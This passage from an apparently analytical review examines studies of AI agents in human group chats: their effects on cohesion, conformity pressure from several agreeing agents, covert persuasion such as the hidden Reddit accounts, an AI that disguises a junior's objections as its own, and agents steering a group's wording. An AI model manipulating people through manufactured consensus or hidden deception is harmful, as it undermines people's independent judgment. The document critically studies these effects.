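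According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent gathered no more data than the company's email and chat systems already did. People apparently felt watched because it took part in the conversation and commented on their behaviour. Privacy settings alone may not solve this. All members had signed a consent form, and teams could decide whom the agent could message privately, but one interviewee did not remember anyone agreeing to private messages.

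If people move a conversation to a new chat that includes everyone except the agent, colleagues can still talk to each other freely. But if the new chat includes only a few trusted people, the others lose access to discussions they used to be part of.

One interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which human colleagues stayed silent after the agent reacted to a request for help. They assumed that someone was dealing with it, even if the agent was no help. The agent also sometimes mistook a friendly debate in the chat for a conflict and proposed a meeting. This could create awkwardness between colleagues, who then had to turn down the meeting in front of each other.

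Others had better experiences. The agent found a design document lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people monopolising the conversation to move to a side thread. A manager could imagine that a better version might one day tell them about bad behaviour that no colleague dared to mention.

Interviews like these are useful for discovering effects that nobody had thought to measure, such as the bystander effect. They cannot show how common the effects are, especially since Qadri and colleagues recruited both people who liked the agent and people who did not. It is also unclear how much the agent changed people's behaviour. People already have private chats about hiring, and the researchers did not measure whether candour or use of the team chat fell. It could help to compare message logs from before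 and after the agent arrived with logs from similar teams that did not get one.

### Five weeks in student teams

In a five-week experiment by Nixon and colleagues, 48 students in 17 teams worked with either a questioning or a supportive AI. The study's strengths are random assignment and repeated measurement. Its main analysis covers four sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat.

The students' replies to the AI contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks than their replies to human teammates. So they seem to have been friendlier to each other than to the AI, although they may still have been less friendly to each other than they would have been without an AI.

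Teams with the supportive AI rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. They also used increasingly positive words when they talked about the sessions afterwards. Both patterns were statistically significant in tests that reshuffled the teams between the two AIs 10,000 times (p = 0.015 and p = 0.017). Agreement among students in the chat itself did not clearly follow the same pattern. The researchers also complicated the comparison by revising both AIs after the first session, when the supportive AI's teams had given their low ratings. The changes were equivalent, but they may have improved one AI more than the other.

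Nixon and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, that students grew closer by coping with an unhelpful AI. This resembles the idea that Riedl and colleagues' teams united against a robotic voice. The correlation between low helpfulness ratings and improvement was 0.64, but with 17 teams the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.23 to 0.86. Most of the low ratings went to the supportive AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of its unhelpfulness from the effect of its support. Students in both conditions also said "we" more often as the weeks passed, which probably happens in most teams that meet regularly.

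A sample this small can support the claim that the two AIs had different effects if the difference is large, but it cannot show precisely how large. The standardised difference in how the collaboration ratings changed was 1.30, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.35, a range that runs from a small effect to a very large one.

### Displacement or design?

One explanation for these results is that people turn to each other less because the AI already provides help, ideas or encouragement. Another is that the AI's design can determine whether it brings people closer or makes them more distant.

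Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) found some support for both in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They asked 248 office workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI and to rate how likely they would be to seek and use a colleague's feedback. Across 2,444 ratings, people were less inclined to involve the colleague in scenarios where they had used AI, most of all for brainstorming, which is consistent with displacement. But among the AI scenarios, they were more inclined to seek help if they had used the AI in a shared workspace where colleagues could see the exchange.

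These were intentions in imaginary situations, and the AI was a tool for one person's work instead of a member of the group. The study included only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so the results may not apply to people who avoid it.

A small experiment with real conversations also suggests that it matters whether people use an AI together. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs discussed plans for a school over video with a talking AI named Lisa. Each pair tried three arrangements: Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak at any time, waited at the edge until someone invited her in, or was available only in private breakout rooms.

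When Lisa was in the shared space, the two people looked out for each other. She tended to side with whoever had the stronger opinion, and that person often softened their position or brought their partner's view back into the discussion. One participant worried that their partner's ideas "were getting crowded out". With the private rooms, pairs were more competitive and used what Lisa had told them to support their own side, much like the friends with their "dueling ChatGPT responses". The evidence for this difference comes mainly from observation and interviews, and no pair held a discussion without Lisa.

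Most of these experiments compared one version of an AI with another, so they could not detect an effect that all the versions shared. The mountain-rescue experiment, in which students felt less belonging with an AI teammate, did include all-human teams, but in the other teams the AI replaced a student. So displacement has had few fair tests, and the evidence that design matters is stronger partly because researchers have tested it more often.

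The two explanations are compatible, and which one applies may depend on what the AI does. In Sebo's experiment, the robot gave the kind of encouragement that teammates would otherwise have given each other, and the teammates seem to have given less. In the workplace chats, Team Agent responded to requests for help, and colleagues held back. The robot in the railway game gave the players something to laugh about and reply to, without taking over anything they usually did for each other.

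If this is right, an agent that answers every question in a team channel will reduce how much colleagues help each other, however friendly it is. An agent that names a colleague who has solved the same problem might increase that help. Researchers could test this by adding each kind of agent to complete human teams, leaving other teams without one, and counting how often people help each other over several weeks.

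## Can AI participants change what group members think?

AI participants can change what people say in a conversation and what they report believing straight afterwards. It is much less clear whether these changes last, because the main experiments did not include later follow-ups.

Suppose ChatGPT recommends the coast to the four friends, and the one who thought it too expensive writes "OK, sounds good". She has changed what she says. If she would also choose the coast in a secret ballot that evening, she has changed her private opinion, at least for now. If she still thinks a month later that the coast is worth the money, the change has lasted. She might also agree in the chat to avoid an argument and then vote against the coast in secret, or argue against it in the chat and change her mind afterwards.

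An AI participant can change a group's decision without persuading anyone, because most groups decide based on what members say. If members agree with the AI publicly but not privately, the group can end up with a plan that few of them want.

### What people say: political chats with AI colleagues

In June 2026, Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University published an experiment on what people say when the others in a chat lean one way. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), 360 Americans imagined that they had just started a new job and that three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. One colleague raised a topic, gave an opinion and asked the newcomer for theirs. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools. The colleagues were AI agents instructed to defend either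 liberal or conservative positions, and participants knew from the start that the colleagues were AI.

GPT-5.2 then read each conversation and rated the participant's stated position from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones. In a second experiment, participants also reported their own ideology beforehand. After adjusting for this, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38. People's own ideology explained 22 per cent of the differences in their stated positions, and the chat's leaning explained 4 per cent. That 4 per cent corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between the two kinds of chat, which is modest but large enough to matter in an evenly split group.

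Dolan (2026) points out in *People shift their political opinions to match the room* that people can scroll past a controversial topic on a large public platform, while silence in a small chat draws attention. The colleagues in this experiment also asked directly for an opinion. But the article's title goes further than its results, which concern what people wrote rather than whether their opinions changed. A newcomer who privately wants stricter gun laws might tell conservative colleagues that she sees both sides, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

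The effect could be larger or smaller in a real workplace. Real colleagues can hold a remark against someone for years, which should increase the pressure, but participants who knew that nothing was at stake may have found it easy to play an agreeable new employee. The rating method could also have exaggerated the gap if the colleagues' messages influenced how GPT-5.2 interpreted ambiguous replies.

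### What people report afterwards: one agent or several

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured opinions with a questionnaire before and after the conversation. In the study, 94 people discussed two questions with one, three or five AI agents: whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads, and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents took the participant's side on one question and opposed it on the other. Here too, participants knew they were talking to AI.

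The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in every version. Either a single agent presented them all or several agents took turns. GPT-4 added only short replies to what the participant wrote. So if three agents were more persuasive than one, the cause was the number of voices and their visible agreement, not better arguments.

On a six-point scale, participants moved 0.51 points towards the opinion of three agents who disagreed with them, but 0.16 points away from that of a single agent who did. The difference of 0.67 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.1. When the two questions were analysed separately, the number of agents made a difference for video games but not for self-driving cars (p = 0.92), so the effect may depend heavily on the topic.

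| | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average move towards an extreme when the agents agreed with the participant (points) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Participants who described some change of opinion when the agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Participants who described pressure to agree | 3% | 12% | 20% |

When the agents agreed with participants, participants' views became more extreme with five agents than with three. The effect of a single agent fell between these two and did not differ significantly from either, so the results do not support a simple rule that more agreeing agents make people more extreme.

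Song and colleagues suggest that five agents who disagree with a person can harden that person's views, which they attribute to reactance, the tendency to resist persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), the university's summary, presents the hardening as a finding, but the evidence for it is weak. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift in opinion than one, but no test showed that they moved people further from the agents' position, and more participants described a change of opinion with five agents than with three. Reactance is a reasonable hypothesis that a larger experiment could test.

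The evidence that participants felt pressure is better. Participants with five agents agreed more strongly with statements such as "I felt like I had to agree" than participants with one. The difference on a seven-point scale was about 0.7 points when the topic was self-driving cars and 0.8 when it was video games. Even with five agents, the average was slightly below the middle of the scale. The percentages in the table's last row represent only one, four and six people. One of them compared the agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Some of the pressure came from another agent that hosted the discussion and announced that the others all agreed. A product that displays "3 of 3 agents agree" might have the same effect.

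Younger participants seemed more susceptible to the agents. Among those with three agents, someone ten years younger moved about 0.26 points further towards the agents on video games. Among those with five, someone ten years younger reported about 0.35 points more pressure on self-driving cars. Neither pattern appeared with a single agent. These results are tentative because they come from about 30 people per version and many tests. If they are right, they weaken one of the main findings, because the participants with five agents were almost seven years younger on average than those with one. Age could account for about a third of the extra pressure they reported on self-driving cars.

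### Agreement among agents as evidence

Participants with more agents did not report more informational influence, meaning they did not feel better informed or more persuaded. Song and colleagues think this is because people expect several agents to draw on the same data, and so treat their agreement as repetition rather than as the confirmation a human group would provide.

A later experiment suggests that this depends on the question. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) had 127 people judge a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a matter of preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages from three GPT-4o agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant. In another,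 one opposed the participant and two agreed. In the third, one agent was opposed at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

Opinions on factual statements changed most when all three agents opposed the participant. On matters of preference, such as questions about cars and video games, opinion change did not differ between the versions. People may therefore treat agreement among agents as evidence when a question has a correct answer.

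However, participants' opinions did not always move towards the agents' position. Lee and Lee found a clear difference in how far opinions moved, but not in which direction. Some participants checked the agents' claims and became more certain of their original answer. Moving towards the agents was not necessarily an improvement either, because the agents opposed whatever the participant had first said. Participants who had answered correctly therefore faced three agents arguing for something false.

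How agents come to agree can also affect confidence. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee report that participants ended up more confident in factual judgments when they watched the agents switch sides one by one than when a single agent kept disagreeing. Gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, but some participants found the unexplained switches suspicious and began to resist.

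### Whether the change lasts

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that majorities mostly win quick public agreement, while a minority that sticks to its position can slowly change people's private views in a lasting way. Lee and Lee designed their experiment with this theory in mind and think that a lone dissenting agent may lead some people to reconsider later. But the differences between the versions did not change detectably over the four rounds (p = 0.95), and each task took only about 11 minutes.

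One-to-one conversations with an AI can have lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. GPT-4 answered each person's specific reasons with evidence. An opinion that someone adopts because three agents agreed could fade much faster once the agents have gone. To find out, researchers would have to question group members again, privately, after several weeks.

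### Other humans in the conversation

Each participant faced the agents alone in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, and in the political chats. Having other humans in the group could make the agents less influential. A second person who shares the participant's view would be an ally, and having an ally made Asch's participants much less likely to conform. People can also ask each other privately whether what the agents are saying makes sense.

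But other humans could also add to the agents' influence. If the agents persuade one member, that person's agreement may convince the others, who have better reason to regard a colleague as an independent source. An agent can also change who is in the majority without persuading anybody. If four colleagues are evenly split, an AI teammate that takes a side makes it three against two.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had an AI agent try to persuade a person and a second AI agent at the same time. People changed their attitudes more if the second agent was persuaded, and less if it held out. Researchers do not yet know how this would work with a second human who could disagree with both agents.

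Some evidence suggests that talking to an AI can affect a person's later conversation with another human. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. Those who talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more, although they trusted it less. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner.

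An AI can also influence opinions indirectly, by changing whom people talk to and therefore which arguments they hear. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), 557 people in 60 sessions discussed political controversies and could move between groups. A language model suggested messages to some of them but posted nothing itself. People who received suggestions based on their own stance grouped more with others who agreed with them, while suggestions that were also based on other members' views led to more mixed groups.

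### An AI on the side of the dissenter

An AI participant can also play devil's advocate, which means arguing against the option the majority favours, whether or not one believes the arguments. When a human takes this role, colleagues may resent the criticism or dismiss it as an act. An AI has no career to risk by objecting, but colleagues can dismiss its objections just as easily.

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues used a large language model to build an early AI devil's advocate. It joined groups making decisions with a recommendation from a separate AI, and challenged either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. Challenging the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. The researchers did not test what happens when the person who disagrees is also the least powerful member of the group.

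Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied that situation with 96 people in 24 groups. In each group, they randomly chose three people to be seniors and one to be a junior who disagreed with them. A typical task was deciding whom to promote to team leader.

The study compared ordinary discussions with two kinds of AI support. In the first, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question, because earlier research suggested that questions prompt more critical thinking than direct contradiction. In the second, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own opinion. The AI kept posting its own counterarguments so that the seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior. An ordinary anonymous channel would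 have revealed that somebody in the group disagreed, and with only one junior, the seniors could have guessed who.

The counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction. With the private channel, juniors participated more, but they felt less psychologically safe and were less satisfied. This was the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had expected. One plausible explanation is that juniors had to watch the seniors dismiss their argument as the AI's and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. They may also have worried that the seniors would recognise the argument as theirs, or disliked how the AI had rephrased it. The sample contained only 24 juniors, and their junior role lasted only for the experiment, which differs from having a boss who decides on your promotion.

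The effects on the majority are less clear. Lee and colleagues set out to measure psychological safety, engagement, satisfaction and mental workload, none of which shows whether the seniors changed their minds. The experiment with three agents offers limited evidence, because participants with two agents on their side and one against were in the majority. On factual statements, these participants changed their opinions less by the end than participants whom all three agents opposed. However, some of them regarded the supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed more independent. People in the majority may therefore take a lone AI dissenter seriously without often changing their minds.

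### When steering helps a group think and when it manipulates

Group members always influence one another. The first speaker and the boss sway the others, and a junior member's silence can make a bad plan look unanimous. If an AI posts an objection that someone had but was afraid to raise, the group gets an argument it would otherwise have missed, and senior members can still check it and reject it. This is the best argument for letting an AI steer a discussion, and it is strongest when fear or rank has kept people quiet, because the majority has not had to answer its critics.

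The experiment by Song and colleagues is the best argument for calling some steering manipulation. Three agents changed people's views more than one agent making exactly the same arguments, so better reasons could not explain the difference. Because agents sharing a script do not offer independent judgments, a company that gives one model three names and three cartoon faces gains influence without giving people any more reason to agree. Lee and Lee call this "consensus theater" and warn that it could serve political or commercial ends.

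Song and colleagues also see good uses for such pressure, such as helping people stop smoking. Knowingly choosing five encouraging agents seems no more manipulative than joining a support group. But in a group chat, a member who adds the agents exposes everyone else to the pressure too.

A natural test of an AI participant's influence is whether it would survive if everyone knew how it worked. Covert persuasion, such as the experiment with hidden AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, clearly fails this test. But passing it is not enough, because the participants who felt pressure from three or five agents knew the agents were AI. They may not have known that the arguments came from a fixed list. Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share sources or memory, and asking users to pause and give their own reasons when opinions converge quickly.

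The junior's private channel is harder to judge. Its defenders can say that the deception protects someone vulnerable and that the group can still criticize the arguments. However, the seniors may go ahead believing the whole team supports them, when they would have reconsidered if they had known a colleague objected. Since the channel also made juniors feel less safe, the open counterarguments currently look like the better choice.

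Another approach is to judge the influence by its results. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* uses deliberative polls as a benchmark. In these polls, a representative sample of people receives and discusses balanced information, and organisers measure how opinions change. The researchers took data from four such polls with 2,460 participants in total, then had more than 4,000 Americans discuss one of the same topics with one of six AI models. The comparison assumes that opinions in the polls changed mainly for good reasons, such as new information and reflection. Even if they did, an AI could score well by producing the same changes through pressure alone.

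Designers can also try to keep the AI from steering people at all. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instructs its AI not to argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise the user's stance, or try to make the user less extreme. This protects people from the AI's opinions but not from the majority's, so a junior member who is afraid of three senior ones might be better off with an AI that argues.

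Developers could measure how much of an AI's influence comes from pressure. They could have one agent make an argument to some human groups and three agents make the same argument to others, then ask each member privately what they think, that day and a month later. If more people agree after hearing three agents than after hearing one, the extra agreement is due to pressure. Developers could remove that pressure by having one agent speak for all those that run on the same model.

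## Can AI participants set a group's language and norms?

If a group includes enough AI agents that write alike, the agents can change the words people use and how people describe what they see. The evidence comes from a game in which people earned money for describing a shape the same way as their partner. No experiment has yet shown that AI agents can give a group of people a new social norm, such as an expectation that everyone answers messages at weekends.

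A convention is a way of speaking or acting that a group settles on when other ways would have worked as well. For example, a thumbs-up in a team chat could mean "I have read this" or "I will do this". Either meaning works if everyone uses the same one, and teams rarely discuss which to use.

### How a convention arises without a decision

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, asked groups of 24 to 96 people to name a face in a photograph. In each round, software paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name without seeing the other's choice. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. They then saw what their partner had typed. Participants didn't know how large the group was, and they earned nothing for group-wide agreement.

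At first, almost everyone fails to match their partner. Ana types "Emma", Ben types "Sara", and each now knows two names that others might use. If "Sara" happens to be slightly more common than the rest, people who type it match slightly more often, so they keep it, and partners who failed to match them may try it next. "Sara" then becomes more common and even more likely to match. In groups of 24, one name had spread to more than 60 per cent of the members by round 12, and everyone used it by rounds 20 to 22.

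This worked only because people kept meeting new partners. In other groups, each person could play with only four others. Pairs in these groups often agreed sooner, but different neighbourhoods settled on different names and kept them. After 25 rounds, the most popular name had reached only about a third of the group on average.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

Once everyone uses the same name, anyone who switches loses money, so a convention should be hard to change. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added people working for them who always typed a different name.

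In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 to 31 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent were. In one case, a single extra person in the minority was enough to make the new name spread.

A quarter of a group can get the rest to adopt a new name because of chance and feedback. Suppose people remember their last 12 encounters and use whichever name was more common in them. If 15 per cent of the group always types the new name, the chance that someone has seen it in at least seven of those 12 encounters is about 1 in 1,500. If 25 per cent do, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, so the next person switches sooner.

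Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises if people remember more encounters, but stays below 50 per cent. People may also be attached to an old convention for reasons other than money.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions with each other in the same way. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), 24 copies of a model played a similar game with ten letters instead of names. Each agent saw only its last five encounters, and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. With three of the four models tested, the agents shared a convention by about round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

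The agents also developed preferences as a group that they did not show individually. In a version with only the letters Q and M, an agent based on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time on its first move. After two failed encounters, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Such differences accumulate as agents meet, so groups settled on M more often. A developer who tests one agent for neutrality could therefore miss a bias that appears when many copies interact.

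Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed minorities of agents. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run in which six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention within 162 encounters (between 13 and 14 per agent). That share of committed agents matches the human threshold of 25 per cent, but the range across models suggests that this threshold is not a general rule for AI.

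Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models may therefore be reproducing research in their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as one against a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have kept different letters, the population would never have agreed on one, and no minority could have overturned a convention.

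The reply convincingly explains how the whole population came to agree, although the models' training probably explains some of their individual moves. The origin of those moves matters little for people who share a group with such agents, because an agent that keeps repeating the same word has the same effect on them whether it learned to do so from research papers or from the game.

### People and agents in the same group

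Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, combined the two kinds of experiment. They recruited 127 people from universities in China and formed groups of 24 with 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 AI agents. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images.

Everyone saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, each member described it to a random partner in one English sentence, without first seeing the partner's sentence. Members then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were, which determined their pay. People knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were.

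Similarity here is again the cosine between two sentences' vectors, as in Group Communication Analysis. For each member i, Chen and colleagues averaged the similarity to the other 23 members in round t, which gives yᵢ(t). The group's consensus strength is

C(t) = (1/N) × Σ [yᵢ(t) − ȳᵢ + ȳ],

where N is 24, ȳᵢ is the member's own average over all rounds and ȳ is the average over all members and rounds. The two corrections cancel out when one adds up the whole group, so C(t) is simply the average similarity of all 276 pairs. But they make the members' individual scores less spread out, which can make differences between groups look more certain than they are.

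| AI agents | Humans | Consensus strength in the last round | Change from the all-human group | Illustration: nobody influences anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | +8% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% | 0.60 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% | 0.62 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 | +4% | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large majority restores agreement around the agents' descriptions. In groups with eight or more agents, the humans moved significantly further towards the agents' starting descriptions than the agents moved towards the humans'. In groups with three agents, the agents moved further than the humans, but three agents are too few for a reliable comparison (p = 0.135).

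Some of this pattern could arise without any influence. The last column of the table shows the group's average similarity if two humans' descriptions always have a similarity of 0.70, two agents' 0.90, and a human's and an agent's 0.45. The average falls and then recovers as the number of agents grows, because mixed pairs are most common when the group is evenly split. With 18 agents, more than half of all pairs consist of two agents, and only 15 of the 276 pairs consist of two humans. High consensus strength in that group is therefore weak evidence that the humans agreed with each other. Reporting the similarity among humans separately would be more informative.

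A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group per condition. The five conditions had 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 human participants, exactly enough for one group each. The paper's tests compare the members of one group with the members of another, so even a p-value below 0.001 cannot show how much two all-human groups would have differed by chance. This is especially risky when studying conventions, because an early accident can decide which convention a group adopts. When Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the letter game 40 times with the same model, different letters won in different runs.

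The 8 per cent rise with three agents is therefore weak evidence that a few agents help. There is better evidence for the fall in the middle, because two further groups with eight agents, which had extra instructions, and the group with 12 agents also ended with low agreement.

### Words and ideas

Chen and colleagues also traced who had started the words and ideas that survived. They took every word that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. Then they corrected for the size of the two sides:

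agent score of a word = (a ÷ p) ÷ [(a ÷ p) + (h ÷ q)],

where a and h are the numbers of uses by agents and humans, and p and q are the agents' and humans' shares of the group. Suppose that in the group with eight agents, agents used "triangle" seven times in those rounds and humans used it nine times. Then a ÷ p is 21, h ÷ q is 13.5, and the score is 21 ÷ 34.5 = 0.61. A score of 0.5 would mean that agents and humans used the word equally often per head.

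The average score of the surviving words, weighted by how often members used them at the end, is the agents' lexical contribution, C_lex. For ideas, software sorted the descriptions into clusters that mentioned similar objects, attributes and relations. The same calculation with clusters instead of words gives the conceptual contribution, C_con. The conceptual-lexical ratio compares the two:

CLR = (C_con + 0.01) ÷ (C_lex + 0.01).

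The 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio above 1 means the agents contributed more to the group's ideas than to its vocabulary, relative to their numbers.

With eight agents, C_lex was 0.607 and the ratio was 0.599, so C_con must have been about 0.36 (0.599 × 0.617 − 0.01). In the early rounds, the agents used the surviving words about one and a half times as often per head as humans did, but the surviving ideas only a little more than half as often. This could happen if people borrowed words such as "asymmetrical" from the agents but kept their own ideas, such as describing a rabbit.

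Chen and colleagues write that agents that made up a third of this group contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words. They misread their own measure, which already corrects for the size of the two sides. In the "triangle" example, the agents account for seven of 16 early uses, or 44 per cent.

The ratio rose to 1.24 with 12 agents and 1.27 with 18. In the group with 18, C_con was 1, its maximum, which means that no human used any surviving idea in the first three rounds after it appeared. This may not indicate complete control, because there may have been very few surviving ideas. The software could sort a group's descriptions into as few as two clusters, and the researchers tuned its settings separately for each group.

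### Why people moved towards the agents

The agents were similar to each other from the start because they had the same training. To choose the tangram, the researchers had the same model describe each candidate ten times, and kept only figures whose descriptions had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.70. The all-human group needed 40 rounds to reach 0.695. If the agents described the figure in the game much as the model had in this test, their descriptions were about as similar at the start as the humans' were at the end.

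The agents also changed less during the game. Chen and colleagues measured how far members kept their own wording and how far they moved towards a partner's:

persistence of i in round r = sim(own sentence in r, own sentence in r − 1)

adoption of i in round r = sim(own sentence in r, partner's sentence in r) − sim(own sentence in r − 1, partner's sentence in r),

where "sim" is the cosine similarity. In the first 20 rounds, humans had higher adoption than agents. In the last 20, both sides settled down, but the humans' behaviour changed more. Their persistence rose by 0.143, compared with 0.059 for the agents.

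The formula for adoption is flawed because it uses the sentence the partner was writing in the same round. Partners wrote at the same time, so nobody could have adopted that sentence. The formula instead measures whether people moved towards what members of the group were currently writing. To measure copying, it would have to use the sentence the person had seen in the previous round.

Humans probably adopt the agents' wording because it is more consistent than that of other humans. A person who describes a shape as a rabbit may meet one human who sees a bowing man and another who sees a boat, but the agents she meets all write something similar about triangles, even ten rounds later. The agents' wording becomes the safest guess about what the next partner will write. In the group with 18 agents, about 78 per cent of a human's partners were agents, so copying them was the best way to earn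 money.

Eighteen people who all saw triangles and rarely changed their minds might have had the same effect, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Copies of one model usually arrive with the same description, which is rare among 18 strangers.

Three further groups, each with 16 people and eight agents, tested which properties of the agents mattered.

| Eight agents | Consensus strength | Conceptual-lexical ratio |
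|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partners | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | About 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents made agreement harder and seem to have had more influence on the ideas that survived. Adaptive agents had less influence on ideas but did not make agreement easier. Chen and colleagues infer that agents have most influence if they adapt early and hold firm later. The experiment did not test this directly, because no group had agents instructed to change their behaviour halfway through. The ratio can also rise because agents contribute fewer words, even if their influence on ideas does not increase.

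With the same number of agents running on a smaller model, the group agreed more than the all-human group had. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent, so people had no stable description to move towards. If so, more capable models may disrupt or steer a group with fewer agents, and a limit such as "at most one agent for every seven people" would soon be out of date.

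### From rabbits to triangles

The descriptions that the groups agreed on also changed. With three agents, the typical words in the last five rounds included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated each description from 0 to 1. The rating for comparing the figure to a real thing, such as an animal, fell from 0.80 in the group with three agents to 0.05 in the group with 18. The rating for treating the figure as a whole fell from 0.69 to 0.35, and the rating for describing it as doing something fell from 0.39 to zero. The words also became more abstract, while the number of ideas per ten words fell only slightly, from 5.4 to 5.3.

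In the group with 18 agents, the agents wrote three quarters of the descriptions, so much of this change could reflect who was writing. But the six humans, who wrote the rest, must have stopped describing a sitting rabbit too. Otherwise the average for action could not have been zero, and the average for comparisons would have been closer to 0.2 than to 0.05. This is the experiment's best evidence that agents can change how people describe something, although it comes from only six people.

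Models other than Qwen also give geometric descriptions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs took turns describing tangrams so that the partner could pick the right one from a grid. When two humans played, 68 per cent of descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5 per cent when two copies of GPT-5 played.

Pairs of the same kind also understood each other better. In the last ten of 50 turns, two humans chose the right figure 93 per cent of the time and two copies of GPT-5 did so 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for a human paired with GPT-5. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models which process images and text had trouble building a shared vocabulary with people. This difficulty could explain why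 agreement was lowest in the groups where people often met both humans and agents.

Whether the people or the AI adapts more may depend on the task. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) mentions a puzzle experiment in which people adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more often than it adopted theirs.

Developers can change an agent's style more easily than its understanding. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies, 53 per cent of the descriptions in its games with humans were analogies, and the messages became as short as those between humans. Accuracy improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. A similar instruction might have kept the "rabbit" description in use in the group with 18 agents, though perhaps in a form set by the agents.

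### Agreement without approval

People who adopted the agents' way of describing the figure did not necessarily like it. In a questionnaire after the game, people who had played with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people who had played with three (p = 0.004). If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had played with three agents would agree more about 87 per cent of the time. People with 18 agents also tended to think AI had led the group more, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

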